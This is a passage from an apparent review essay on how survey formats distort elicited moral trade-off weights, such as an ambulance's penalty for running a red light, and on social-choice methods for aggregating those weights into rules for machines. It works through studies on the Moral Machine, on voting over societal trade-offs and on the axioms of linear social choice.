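On average, participants favoured direct killing in every format, but individual rankings flipped. The students in the last row answered in both formats about two weeks apart, and a gap of 33 percentage points means they reversed themselves on at least a third of the pairs. Some of the gap could be noise, since more careless answers in one format would pull its result towards 50%. But choosing between two acts is easier than matching, so matching would probably produce more errors.

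Another of the poster's studies comes closest to eliciting an exchange rate. When asked whether it is right to kill one person directly to save 50, participants said yes in 67% of scenarios. Others had to say how many lives the killing would have to save to be right, and they named 50 or fewer in about 93% of scenarios. The difference is 1.8 in log-odds, almost as large as the whole penalty of 2 in the ambulance survey, though the two surveys' log-odds units may differ. Part of this difference may come from people who think no number is enough, since a question that asks for a number gives them no natural way to say so. If people treated red lights the same way, asking "How many minutes would it have to save?" would produce a much smaller rule penalty than asking "Should it run the light to save six minutes?"

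Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, attribute such reversals to what each format draws attention to. When choosing or rating, people tend to favour an option's qualitative or emotionally charged features, while matching makes them trade off quantities. In their studies, 500 people judged cancer treatment programmes that offered either better survival or less suffering. Survival counted for more in matching than in choice or rating.

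Researchers usually describe a rule violation qualitatively and an outcome with a number, so pairwise choices will tend to produce larger rule penalties than matching. They can change this by describing the violation differently. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, asked how much punishment people deserved for negligent acts. Some descriptions said that a driver "was extremely drunk", and others that he "drank eight beers". In matching, participants' answers most consistently followed whichever feature the description expressed as a number. A survey might therefore find one penalty for "moderate speeding" and another for "15 km/h over the limit", even if respondents understood these to be the same offence.

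People's ratings can also change when they see the options together. In the 2023 poster, participants who saw only one kind of killing rated indirect killing well above direct killing (1.32 against 0.13). Those who saw both kinds on one page rated them almost equally, with direct killing slightly higher (0.59 against 0.50). *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) cautions against comparing ratings from separate groups, because people may use the same scale differently depending on what they are rating. However, Landy and colleagues found the same reversal when each participant gave both kinds of rating.

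Adding an option can also change how people choose between the existing ones. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical decisions. In an attraction effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes people more likely to choose that original option. A logit choice model with fixed weights can't reproduce this, because in that model a third option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of the original two.

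The order of the questions also affects people's answers, which *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes as well established in moral psychology. Expertise doesn't seem to protect against this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of research on this and other irrelevant influences, considers the evidence suggestive but not strong, because many of the studies have weak methods. Researchers can show the questions in random order, as Freedman and colleagues did with kidney patients. This balances the effect across the group, but each person's weights still partly reflect the order they saw.

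### Skipping the question

Most dilemma studies require an answer, which can hide differences in how people reach it. The CNI model, which estimates how often consequences and norms decide people's answers, assumes that norms have the same influence whether they forbid or require an action, and that consequences have the same influence in all four versions of a dilemma. If people can only act or refrain from acting, the four versions produce four percentages, which are too few to estimate these influences separately for each version.

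Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2024), in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, let participants skip a dilemma if they were uncertain. With three possible responses, each version produces two independent percentages, or eight across the four versions. Both assumptions failed in an experiment with 486 people and again in a second experiment. One set of parameters therefore does not fit all four versions, but this does not show that the chance to skip changes how people weigh norms and consequences.

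The best-fitting model had eight parameters, whereas a model that keeps the influence of norms and consequences the same across versions has four. The group-level data consist of only eight percentages, so they can't test the larger model. Its estimates also assume that people skip only when neither consequences nor norms decide the answer, although someone might skip because both pull strongly in opposite directions. *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds this kind of conflict to the model. It finds that some versions cause more conflict than others, and favours letting people opt out over forcing an answer.

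One reason for the differences is that the versions in which a norm requires action describe another person who is about to do something harmful, and the participant has to decide whether to overrule that person. Baron and Goodwin had pointed out that overruling a colleague or superior has consequences of its own, such as resentment or weakened authority. A penalty elicited for an ambulance that runs a red light may therefore be wrong for a system that must decide whether to stop a human driver from running one.

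### Looking principled

Respondents may also want to look good, to others or to themselves, and some formats make this cheaper. In *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) gave about 700 people a choice between money for themselves and a €350 donation for tuberculosis treatment, enough to save one life on average. Some made a single choice between the donation and €100. Others saw a list of amounts from €0 to €200 and marked where they would start taking the money. The researchers then drew one amount from the list at random and carried out the respondent's choice for that amount.

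When nobody could link the choices to names, 59% gave up €100 in the single choice and 48% did so on the list. When participants knew that others would see and judge their decisions, 63% gave it up in the single choice and 72% on the list, so the list now produced more donations. The evidence for this reversal is weak (significant only at the 6–7% level), and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The formats did not differ significantly when 366 other people made choices about a university voucher, which had no moral element.

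Their explanation is that a list makes it cheap to look generous. Someone who turns down €100 in the single choice loses €100. If each amount on the list is equally likely to be the one that counts, someone who turns down every amount up to €100 has only about a one-in-two chance of losing anything, and loses €50 on average when they do. In their model, people who care enough about their image turn down every amount on the list, even though a high enough price would persuade them, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that they follow an absolute rule.

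Respondents to a survey about ambulances face no consequences for their answers, which makes it easier to look principled. If residents were shown a list of possible savings at a public meeting, some might reject all of them despite having a definite trade-off rate in mind. The analyst would then overestimate the penalty for running a red light, or might remove that option from the system altogether.

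### Attention, reflection and language

Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, studied how drawing attention to either rules or consequences affects moral judgments. He wrote three versions of each of 14 dilemmas. In the standard version, six people would die unless someone harmed one person. A "vivid" version described the harm more emotively, and a "catastrophe" version put 20 people at risk instead of six. Participants' judgments depended on whether the rule or the consequences stood out more in the dilemma. A different answer to the catastrophe version is reasonable because the facts have changed, whereas the vivid version describes the same act in stronger words.

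Bartels also asked about policies that harmed a resource to prevent greater harm to it, and about policies that let the greater harm happen. When participants judged a harmful policy on its own, their approval depended partly on how strongly they endorsed moral rules. When they judged both policies side by side, the total harm affected their approval but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. Researchers who gave these participants pairwise comparisons, which always show options side by side, might have found little or no penalty for doing harm, while researchers who asked about single policies would have found that the rule against doing harm mattered.

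More thought does not always favour the same side, which complicates choosing the format that makes people think hardest. Lemli and Landy describe matching and side-by-side judgments as more deliberative, and these formats tend to increase the influence of numbers. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that reflection increased the influence of rules. It reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) summarizes in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*. Thinking about reasons, rather than relying on intuition, increased sensitivity to norms in all three experiments but increased sensitivity to consequences only in the second. In the last experiment, another group reflected on their intuitions and did not become more sensitive to norms, so what people think about seems to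 matter more than whether they reflect.

The evidence that a foreign language changes moral judgments is mixed. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) cites an analysis of earlier studies in which people were more willing to push someone off a footbridge to save five others if they read the dilemma in a foreign language. The effect was medium-sized (0.52 standard deviations), but for diverting a trolley with a switch it was only 0.11 and could have been zero. In the paper's own two preregistered studies, Germans who read dilemmas in English answered much like those who read them in German. The first study's final sample was only 64 people, too few to rule out a small effect.

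Nadarevic and colleagues review other studies in which using a foreign language made people less sensitive to both norms and consequences. They suggest that people who struggled to understand the dilemmas may have answered more randomly. If so, a survey in respondents' second language could shrink both weights without changing the exchange rate between them, as with the careless respondents in the ambulance example.

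### From one rule to another

A designer might hope to measure how strictly people follow rules in one setting and use the result in others. *Ends versus Means* (Bénabou, Falk and Henkel, 2024) tested whether people are that consistent. When 593 participants could give either €15 to a charity for children with cancer or €2 to another participant, 93% gave to the charity. The study then made the donation depend on an objectionable act, such as lying to another participant, paying a bribe or making a morally repugnant statement. The six tasks also included a trolley problem and a test of whether people would break a stated rule.

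The share of participants who chose the principle over the better outcome ranged from 20% in the bribery task to 44% in the statement task. Hardly anyone did so in five or six tasks, and only 10% never did. Choices in the trolley problem correlated at 0.16 with choices about lying and had no significant correlation with choices in any other task. Most of the tasks recorded a single either-or choice, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the results don't support using someone's penalty for lying to predict her penalty for bribery, let alone for running a red light.

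In the same study, about 25% of participants refused to sacrifice one person to save three, whether the lives were hypothetical or real. In the real version, participants' decisions affected the expected number of lives saved. This result is more encouraging for survey researchers, because whether a dilemma is real or hypothetical may matter less than which dilemma participants face.

### People, machines and programmers

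The ambulance survey asked what a driver should do, but its results would control a machine. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill another miner on a side track. Each participant read one of four versions, each with a different decision-maker, and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert the train.

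| Decision-maker | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a statement that company engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly. The clearest difference was that support for diverting the train was 13 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot with no mention of programmers (p = 0.001). A designer would care more about the gap between the repairman and the engineers, because it shows whether judgments about a person on the scene can guide decisions about a program. The evidence for that gap is weaker, with support about eight points lower for the engineers on both questions (p = 0.050 and p = 0.058).

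The drop from the robot to the engineers is about 0.67 in log-odds. If the penalty in the ambulance survey grew by the same amount, the exchange rate would rise from 4 minutes to about 5.3. But the miner experiment always set four lives against one, so it can't show whether people put more weight on the rule, put less on the lives, or objected to something else. Researchers would have to vary the number of miners to find out.

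The choice of question also mattered. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, while 43 said that it was permissible but should not happen. A penalty fitted to "Is it permissible?" would therefore be slightly larger than one fitted to "Should it happen?"

Chen and Xie offer two explanations for why people judged programming more strictly. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or they may object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. A designer might satisfy the first objection with a larger rule penalty, but no penalty would satisfy someone who thinks a human should decide. Among participants who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% cited the machine's lack of moral agency in their explanations. Chen and Xie treat this figure as tentative because a language model classified the answers.

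### Can the weights vary with context?

A designer could reply that most of these differences are what one should expect from people with good moral judgment. Running a red light beside a school is worse than running one at an empty junction, and a model can include the difference:

rule penalty = base penalty + (school adjustment × school) + (night adjustment × empty junction at night)

Here "school" is 1 if the junction is beside a school and 0 otherwise, and "night" is 1 at night and 0 by day. Suppose the base penalty is 2, the school adjustment is +1 and the night adjustment is −1. With a benefit weight of 0.5 per minute, the ambulance has to save six minutes to justify running the light beside a school by day, two minutes at night away from a school, and four minutes in the other two cases.

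This is a good reply when the cases differ in ways that matter morally. It can account for the larger number of people at risk in Bartels's catastrophe version, the different judgments of lying and bribery, and the finding by Guzmán and colleagues that the weight on civilians changed when soldiers had volunteered. Gros and colleagues used a simple form of this approach, fitting separate models to critical and non-critical traffic situations. A designer could also use different weights for different countries, if the Moral Machine's country clusters reflect real differences in values. Even the gap between the repairman and the engineers may be reasonable, since a programmer decides in advance for many cases and a repairman decides once.

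The reply fails for the difference between choice and matching. An analyst could fit the survey answers better by adding a term for the question format, but neither format applies when an ambulance reaches a red light. Someone would still have to decide which value of the term to use there, and the survey answers can't determine that. The same problem arises with question order and with whether a neighbour was watching the respondent fill in the form.

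Two of the findings are harder to classify. One is the effect of showing options side by side. This gives people information, since it is hard to judge how good it is to save 100 lives without something to compare it with. That is a reason to prefer side-by-side judgments, but it doesn't explain why choice and matching disagree, since both show the two options together. The other is the effect of mentioning the robot's programmers in Chen and Xie's experiment. Every robot has programmers, so the versions with and without them can describe the same machine, and the lower support in one version may be a response to being reminded of them. A survey meant to guide engineers should probably mention the programmers, because that describes the engineers' situation more fully.

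Even where the reply works, it needs a lot of data. In the ambulance survey, 200 answers gave one exchange rate with a standard error of about 0.4 minutes. Five yes-or-no features of a junction make 32 contexts, so estimating a separate rate for each with the same precision would take 6,400 answers. Ten features would take more than 200,000. The formula above needs far fewer because each feature adds only one adjustment, but it assumes, for example, that a school raises the penalty by the same amount at noon and at midnight. Allowing every pair of ten features to interact would add 45 coefficients.

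A hierarchical model, like the one Kim and colleagues used to estimate individuals' weights, could reduce the data needed for each context by drawing on answers from similar contexts. It would also pull the estimates for unusual contexts towards the average, and a special penalty may matter most in those contexts. Estimating separate weights for each context also leaves no weights for a context that the survey left out, such as a railway crossing.

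Respondents might be able to reconcile the formats themselves, which collecting more data of the same kind won't do. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) found that people judge morally equivalent cases more consistently when they evaluate them repeatedly. A researcher could try the same with formats by showing respondents where their own answers conflict and asking them to resolve it. Suppose a respondent writes that an ambulance would have to save three minutes to justify running a red light, but says it should wait when running the light would save four. She could raise her minimum to more than four minutes or decide that the ambulance should go, and the size of the penalty would depend on which answer she changed.

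## Whose weights should count, and what gives them authority?

Two residents who have each reconciled their own answers may still settle on different exchange rates between moral rules and outcomes. The ambulance can use only one rate at a junction, so someone has to combine the two, and even with only two residents the result depends on the method used.

### Averaging exchange rates

Suppose one resident thinks an ambulance must save 2 minutes to justify running a red light, while another thinks half a minute is enough. The arithmetic mean is 1.25 minutes per violation. The analyst could equally well average violations per minute saved. The residents' rates are then ½ and 2, and the mean is again 1.25, but 1.25 violations per minute is the same as 0.8 minutes per violation. If running the light would save exactly one minute, the ambulance waits under the first average and goes under the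 second, although the residents' opinions are the same.

The geometric mean avoids this inconsistency. For two rates, it is the square root of their product, so rates of 2 and ½ give √(2 × ½) = 1, and inverting both gives the same result. This works because taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the rates, and inverting a rate only changes the sign of its logarithm.

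Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, proposed that society should vote on rates like these. Their main example is how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. They want a shared rate partly because people who act on different rates waste opportunities. Suppose one ambulance company runs a red light to save one minute, while another waits even when it could save nine. If the first waited and the second ran the light, the number of violations would stay the same and patients would gain eight minutes in total.

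They suggest starting from the median vote, which limits the influence of any one voter. If a third resident joined the first two and demanded a million minutes, the geometric mean would jump from 1 to 100, but the median would be 2. A voter also can't gain by exaggerating when the median decides a single rate.

Using the median causes problems when there are more than two things to compare. In the researchers' example, three people vote on forest clearance, gasoline and trash.

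| | Gallons of gasoline per acre of forest | Bags of trash per gallon | Bags of trash per acre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter is consistent, because their first two numbers multiply to give the third. The medians are inconsistent, because the first two multiply to 400 (200 × 2), which is not the third median. Similarly, if a designer asked residents to compare minutes, violations and collision risk in pairs, there might be no set of three weights that reproduces all three medians.

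In *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016) look for the consistent set of rates with the smallest total distance from everyone's votes. If they measure distance by subtracting one rate from another, the answer for the three voters is 200, 1.5 and 300. But if they measure forest in units 10,000 times smaller, the rate between gasoline and trash changes from 1.5 to 2, even though that rate doesn't involve forest. Measuring the distance between the logarithms of the rates prevents this. They prove that, among rules of this type, only the logarithmic one is unaffected by the choice of units and always gives the median when there are two activities.

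The logarithmic rule can still produce ties. For the three voters, 1.5 and 2 bags per gallon give the same total distance if another rate changes to match. With only the two residents and the red light, any rate from half a minute to 2 minutes does equally well.

How an analyst divides up the question can also change the answer. Suppose three residents think of running a red light as two separate wrongs, endangering pedestrians and weakening respect for the law. The first says the danger is as bad as 2 minutes of delay and the disrespect as bad as 1. The second says 1 and 2, and the third says 1 and 1. The median for each wrong is 1 minute, for a total of 2. But if the analyst asks about the violation as a whole, the answers are 3, 3 and 2, and the median is 3. The numbers come from a 2015 example about gasoline by Conitzer and colleagues, who conclude that whoever decides how to break an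 activity into parts can have a large influence on the result.

### A resident who would never run the light

Suppose the third resident thinks an ambulance should never run a red light. No amount of time saved would be enough for her, so her exchange rate is infinite. Conitzer and colleagues assume in their 2016 paper that every rate is a positive real number, which leaves her out. The table shows several ways an analyst could include her and the resulting rate for each, in minutes per violation.

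| Method | First two residents | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of minutes per violation | 1.25 | Infinite |
| Arithmetic mean of violations per minute | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | Infinite |
| Median | Anything from 0.5 to 2 | 2 |
| Mean of weights that add up to 1, time in minutes | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of weights that add up to 1, time in seconds | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In the last two rows, the analyst gives each resident one unit of weight to divide between time and the rule. This limits the influence of the third resident, who puts her whole unit on the rule. But the result depends on whether the analyst measures time in minutes or seconds, the same defect that Conitzer and colleagues found in the subtraction method.

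With either method that gives an infinite result, one person in a million could impose an absolute ban on everyone else. With the median, the ban applies to everyone only if a majority share her view, and otherwise her answer counts no more than that of someone who wants 3 minutes.

Taking the median also counts her as naming a very high rate, when she may object to naming any rate. An analyst could hold a separate vote on whether any saving should justify a violation. Suppose 40% say no and are outvoted. The analyst could leave them out and use the median rate among the other 60%, or count them as very high votes, which would raise the rate to one that only about a sixth of the other residents would exceed. Either choice is defensible, and the analyst can't settle which to use from the survey answers.

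### Turning 1.3 million visitors into an electorate

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, combined the weights of far more people, using 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine. They argue that designers can automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions, even without agreed ethical principles.

Their method has four steps:

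1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices.
3. Average everyone's weights to make a single summary model.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to stand in for the voters, and apply a voting rule to the available options.

The vote in the fourth step amounts to picking the option with the highest score under the average weights. The researchers prove that, once the summary model replaces the voters, this option is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules. The designer therefore doesn't have to settle which of these rules to use, and the averaging in the third step decides the outcome.

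To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with those of a simulated vote, in which they drew rankings from the individual models and gave each option points for its position in each ranking. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore rarely changed the outcome, but the test did not check whether the individual models represent the visitors.

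That is doubtful, because each visitor gave about 14 answers and the models had 23 features. In a simulation with only 10 features, choices based on fitted weights matched those based on the true weights 84.3% of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 92.4% after 100. Averaging also gives more influence to visitors whose fitted weights are larger. Some set of 23 weights will usually predict all 14 of a visitor's answers correctly, and making those weights larger improves the fit further, so their size depends on when the software stops or what limits the analyst sets.

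Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept, and intend such a system only for cases where every technical and legal option has failed. They describe a more promising use of the approach at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

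### What happens to a minority

Averaging weights looks like a compromise, but Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that it gives a minority less than its share. They imagine a population of two groups, each with its own weights. A set of two weights can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, with the weight on minutes along one axis and the weight on the rule along the other. Only the arrow's direction affects which option scores higher. If the groups' arrows are at an angle φ, and the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average points away from the majority's arrow by an angle ψ, where

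tan ψ = α sin φ ÷ (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority gets its way in a fraction ψ ÷ φ of the cases where the groups disagree. The table shows the results for a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases where the groups agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 17% | 12.5% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees with the majority most often, because opposing arrows largely cancel out and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

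The result is worse for the minority if people misreport their weights to influence the average. Suppose 70% of residents want a rate of 4 minutes and 30% want 10, so the average is 5.8. If everyone in the majority claims to want about 1.4, the average falls to 4. The minority can exaggerate too, but in Feffer and colleagues' model, where every reported arrow has the same length, the majority can always cancel this out. If the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, they never reach one.

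These results rest on the simplifying assumptions that everyone within a group has the same weights and that disagreements of every kind are equally likely. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose between pictures and had little reason to misrepresent their views, so the first result is more relevant to them than the second. A defender of averaging could add that a majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority nothing, so 12.5% is generous by comparison.

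Whether that defence works depends on how much influence a minority is owed, and the alternatives give it different amounts. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to exaggerate in Feffer and colleagues' model, but the majority wins every dispute. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights gives a 30% minority its way in 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. Freedman's revised kidney algorithm works in a similar way, drawing a new set of weights for each patient-donor pair. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance. In the ambulance service, one patient might wait at a light that another patient's driver ran an hour earlier, only because the lottery picked a different resident. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) instead proposes an "angular mean" of people's weights, which is meant to give groups proportional influence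 without a lottery.

### What linear social choice adds

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, and usually judges methods by whether they meet stated requirements, called axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply it to what they call linear social choice, where each person's preferences come from a weighted sum of the options' features and the collective ranking must too.

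One requirement for a collective ranking is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the ranking must too. Another is that if some set of weights agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the ranking must match the one those weights produce. The usual way of training a reward model, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everybody's pooled answers, can provably fail both requirements.

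A small ambulance survey can produce the first failure. Suppose 70% of residents would approve of an ambulance running a red light to save 2 minutes or more, and the other 30% only to save 10 or more. The survey collects 400 answers about saving 4 minutes, 400 about saving 8, and 20 about saving no time. Approval is 70% at both 4 and 8 minutes, so the fitted curve is almost flat. Approval is zero when no time is saved, but 20 answers are too few to bend the curve much. The model therefore predicts that 55% of residents would approve of running the light for no benefit, and it scores doing so above waiting, although every resident would reject it.

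An analyst could fix this example by asking more often about saving no time. But Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can occur even when every voter ranks all the options and each pair therefore counts equally. A single weighted sum has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may contradict one on which everyone agrees.

Averaging people's separate weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, can't fail in this way if each person's weights reproduce her own preferences. If running the light for nothing scores below waiting under everyone's weights, it also scores below waiting under the average. But averaging can still go against the majority. If the two groups of residents value minutes equally, their average rate is 4.4 minutes, so the ambulance would wait when running the light could save 3 minutes, even though 70% of residents would want it to go.

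Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements. It favours options that beat many others in majority votes, as far as a weighted sum allows, while respecting every unanimous preference. They also prove that no linear rule can respect unanimous preferences if it uses only the majority's choice in each pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which accepts incomplete rankings and violates the two requirements less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

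The majority requirement conflicts with the proportional influence that Feffer and colleagues wanted for minorities. In their two-group population, the majority's weights rank every pair of options as the majority does, so a rule that meets the requirement must adopt those weights, and the minority loses every dispute. The axioms don't settle whether majority rule or proportional influence matters more, so a designer still has to decide.

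Majority votes also ignore how much people care. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study how much total benefit a vote can lose because it sees only rankings. The measure is called distortion:

distortion = total benefit of the best option ÷ total benefit of the option the vote picks

Earlier limits on worst-case distortion grew with the number of options, which made them almost useless for an AI system with countless possible actions. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik show that the limit can depend only on the number of features if people's preferences are weighted sums of those features. For the best rule that involves chance, worst-case distortion grows with the square root of the number of features, so going from 4 features to 16 roughly doubles it. Without chance, it grows at least as fast as the square of that number, so the same change multiplies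 it by 16 or more.

These results depend on the assumption that each person's weights add up to 1. Without a limit like this, one voter with an enormous weight could outweigh everyone else. The same limit restricted the third resident's influence in the ambulance table. It rests on the idea that everyone should have equal influence, and the voters' rankings don't show that they care equally.

### From what people weigh to what a machine should weigh

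Suppose the residents do agree on a method, and it gives a rate of four minutes. The case for using it then looks like this:

- Taken together, people in this community treat four minutes as enough to offset one violation.
- Therefore, the ambulance should run a red light when it would save more than four minutes.

The first statement describes the residents, while the second is about what a machine ought to do. Inferring the second from the first requires another premise, such as that a machine should weigh rules and outcomes as the people around it do. That premise is a moral claim, which a survey can't establish.

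Research with the Moral Machine has moved from describing people's moral judgments to proposing their use in automated decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive, yet he and two of his colleagues also worked on the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues openly acknowledge the change, saying they realized that the data could serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions."

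*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a similar concern about the weights that Kim and colleagues inferred from the same website. Those weights describe what respondents value, whereas a designer wants to know whether the machine's choices are moral. Leaving out features such as race doesn't solve the problem, because the omission is itself an ethical choice. The resulting weights no longer describe the culture accurately, and they still have no ethical foundation.

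The missing premise could be that public judgments are evidence, that people are entitled to contribute their judgments, or that the procedure is fair.

### Are people's judgments evidence of what is right?

If there is a correct exchange rate, we might estimate it better from many people's judgments than from one person's. Suppose the right rate is four minutes, and residents miss it by about three minutes on average, in either direction and independently of one another. The average of 900 answers would then typically be within about a tenth of a minute of the right rate. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier paper's argument that individuals' moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate." Conitzer and colleagues formalize the idea by describing, for each of their rules, a pattern of random errors under which the rule picks the rates most likely to be correct.

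But averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If all 900 residents also underestimated the danger to pedestrians, and this made their answers two minutes too low, the average would be two minutes too low. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives a more serious example. In some parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit these views. The paper contrasts moral questions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was very close, and the organizers could check it by weighing the animal, but nobody can check an exchange rate this way.

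One reply is to test the method on questions with known answers. Conitzer and colleagues suggested in 2015 that some trade-offs are objective, such as the one between two activities whose only harm is the carbon dioxide they emit. If people voted correctly on these, we could have more confidence in their votes on borderline cases. This would be a useful check on factual knowledge, but people who are well informed about carbon dioxide could still be prejudiced against their neighbours.

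A better reply is that experts face the same difficulty. Moral philosophers also test their theories against judgments about particular cases, and the order of questions affects their judgments too. If their judgments are evidence, residents' judgments are presumably some evidence as well.

That is a reason to take the four-minute rate seriously, but not to copy it into the machine. Other evidence can outweigh it, such as accident records showing that residents have underestimated the risk. It also counts for less when everyone shares a known source of error. If asking for a number rather than a yes or no lowers nearly everyone's rate, surveying more people will only measure the distorted rate more precisely.

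### Are affected people entitled to a say?

The second idea is that people should have a say in decisions they have to live with, whether or not they judge well. Pedestrians and patients should therefore have a say in what the ambulance does, even if an engineer's judgment would be just as good. We accept this about many public decisions. A town can choose to spend money on a park instead of a library without showing that parks are objectively better.

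This idea first raises the question of who has had a say. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, while the people a self-driving car might hit include children and people who have never used the site. The Pittsburgh food project did better because its voters included the organizations that receive the food. Having a say also seems to require knowing what one is deciding. Someone who answers 13 dilemmas out of curiosity has not agreed that her answers should govern a car, and Bigman and Gray objected that she had no way to ask that the car treat people equally.

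Even if a survey sampled people perfectly, one could object that a majority has no right to set some of these weights. People may be entitled to a say in how their town spends its money, but it doesn't follow that they may vote on whose life counts for more. If 70% of a town prefers that a car spare residents rather than visitors, a visitor could reasonably reply that the residents had no right to trade away her safety. A majority's preference seems to justify a harm less as the harm to the losing side grows.

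The usual answer is to protect certain rights first and let people decide the rest. Freedman and colleagues did something like this in the kidney exchange, where public priorities could break ties but never reduce the number of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues' system similarly applies the law first. A trade-off rate for ambulances running red lights is a better candidate for public choice than a preference between victims, because anyone might one day be the patient or the pedestrian. But someone who walks past the junction every day and has no ambulance service in her own district bears the risk and gets little of the benefit, so giving her answer the same weight as everyone else's may not be enough.

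### Can a fair procedure give the weights authority?

People who lose an election usually accept the result even though they still think they were right. Perhaps the four-minute rate could gain authority in the same way, if it were chosen by a procedure that gave everyone an equal chance to influence the choice. This would explain why the ambulance should use four minutes rather than five, even if neither figure is more correct. A community needs some rate, as it needs some speed limit, and a fair procedure is a reasonable way to choose one.

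Many procedures look fair but give different rates. Depending on the method, the three residents in the earlier table could get 1.2 minutes, 2 minutes or an absolute ban, even though each method treats them identically. The analyst who picks the method, the features and the wording of the questions may therefore have more influence than any respondent. Voters in an election know the rules in advance and can challenge how officials apply them, but few survey respondents know whether the analyst will use a median or a geometric mean.

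A defender could answer that this calls for better procedures. The ambulance service could publish its method before it collects answers, explain how it will use them, and let residents challenge the result. It could also have residents discuss the question first. Feffer and colleagues recommend deliberation alongside voting, because they doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values.

This makes the idea more plausible, but it also makes the survey less important. If residents debate the four-minute rate, vote on it and can later revise it, the rate would have much the same authority even if it had started as an engineer's guess. The survey would only have provided a starting point. Being able to revise the rate also matters because people's answers change over time.

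### Filtering public judgments through ethical theory

Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane try to combine public judgments with ethical theory in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021). Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium on their own beliefs, comparing general principles with judgments about particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. Savulescu and colleagues propose doing this with the judgments of a whole population, and use the Moral Machine as their main example.

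One proposal is that policymakers should consider public preferences without letting them set policy directly. Policymakers would look for agreement between public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes would have more influence where reasonable people disagree about the ethics, and less where there is an ethical consensus.

Under this filter, policymakers could discard a preference for saving people of high social status, however many people shared it, because the main ethical theories give it little support. In the red-light case, a utilitarian would compare the patient's gain with the danger to others, while someone who starts from duties would ask what justifies an exception to a rule that everyone relies on. Both could accept that an ambulance may sometimes run the light, but neither theory sets the threshold at four minutes, so public attitudes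 would have more influence on the threshold.

The filter is therefore more useful for deciding which weights to allow than for deciding how large they should be. If the public says four minutes and the deliberators' principles seem to support a lower figure, the method has no formula for how much to reduce it. It also gives a lot of power to the people who run the deliberation, who choose which theories to consult and could keep the public judgments they already shared. As a safeguard, they have to give reasons for discarding a judgment, which other people can criticize, whereas an analyst who averages weights doesn't have to explain why any particular preference should count.

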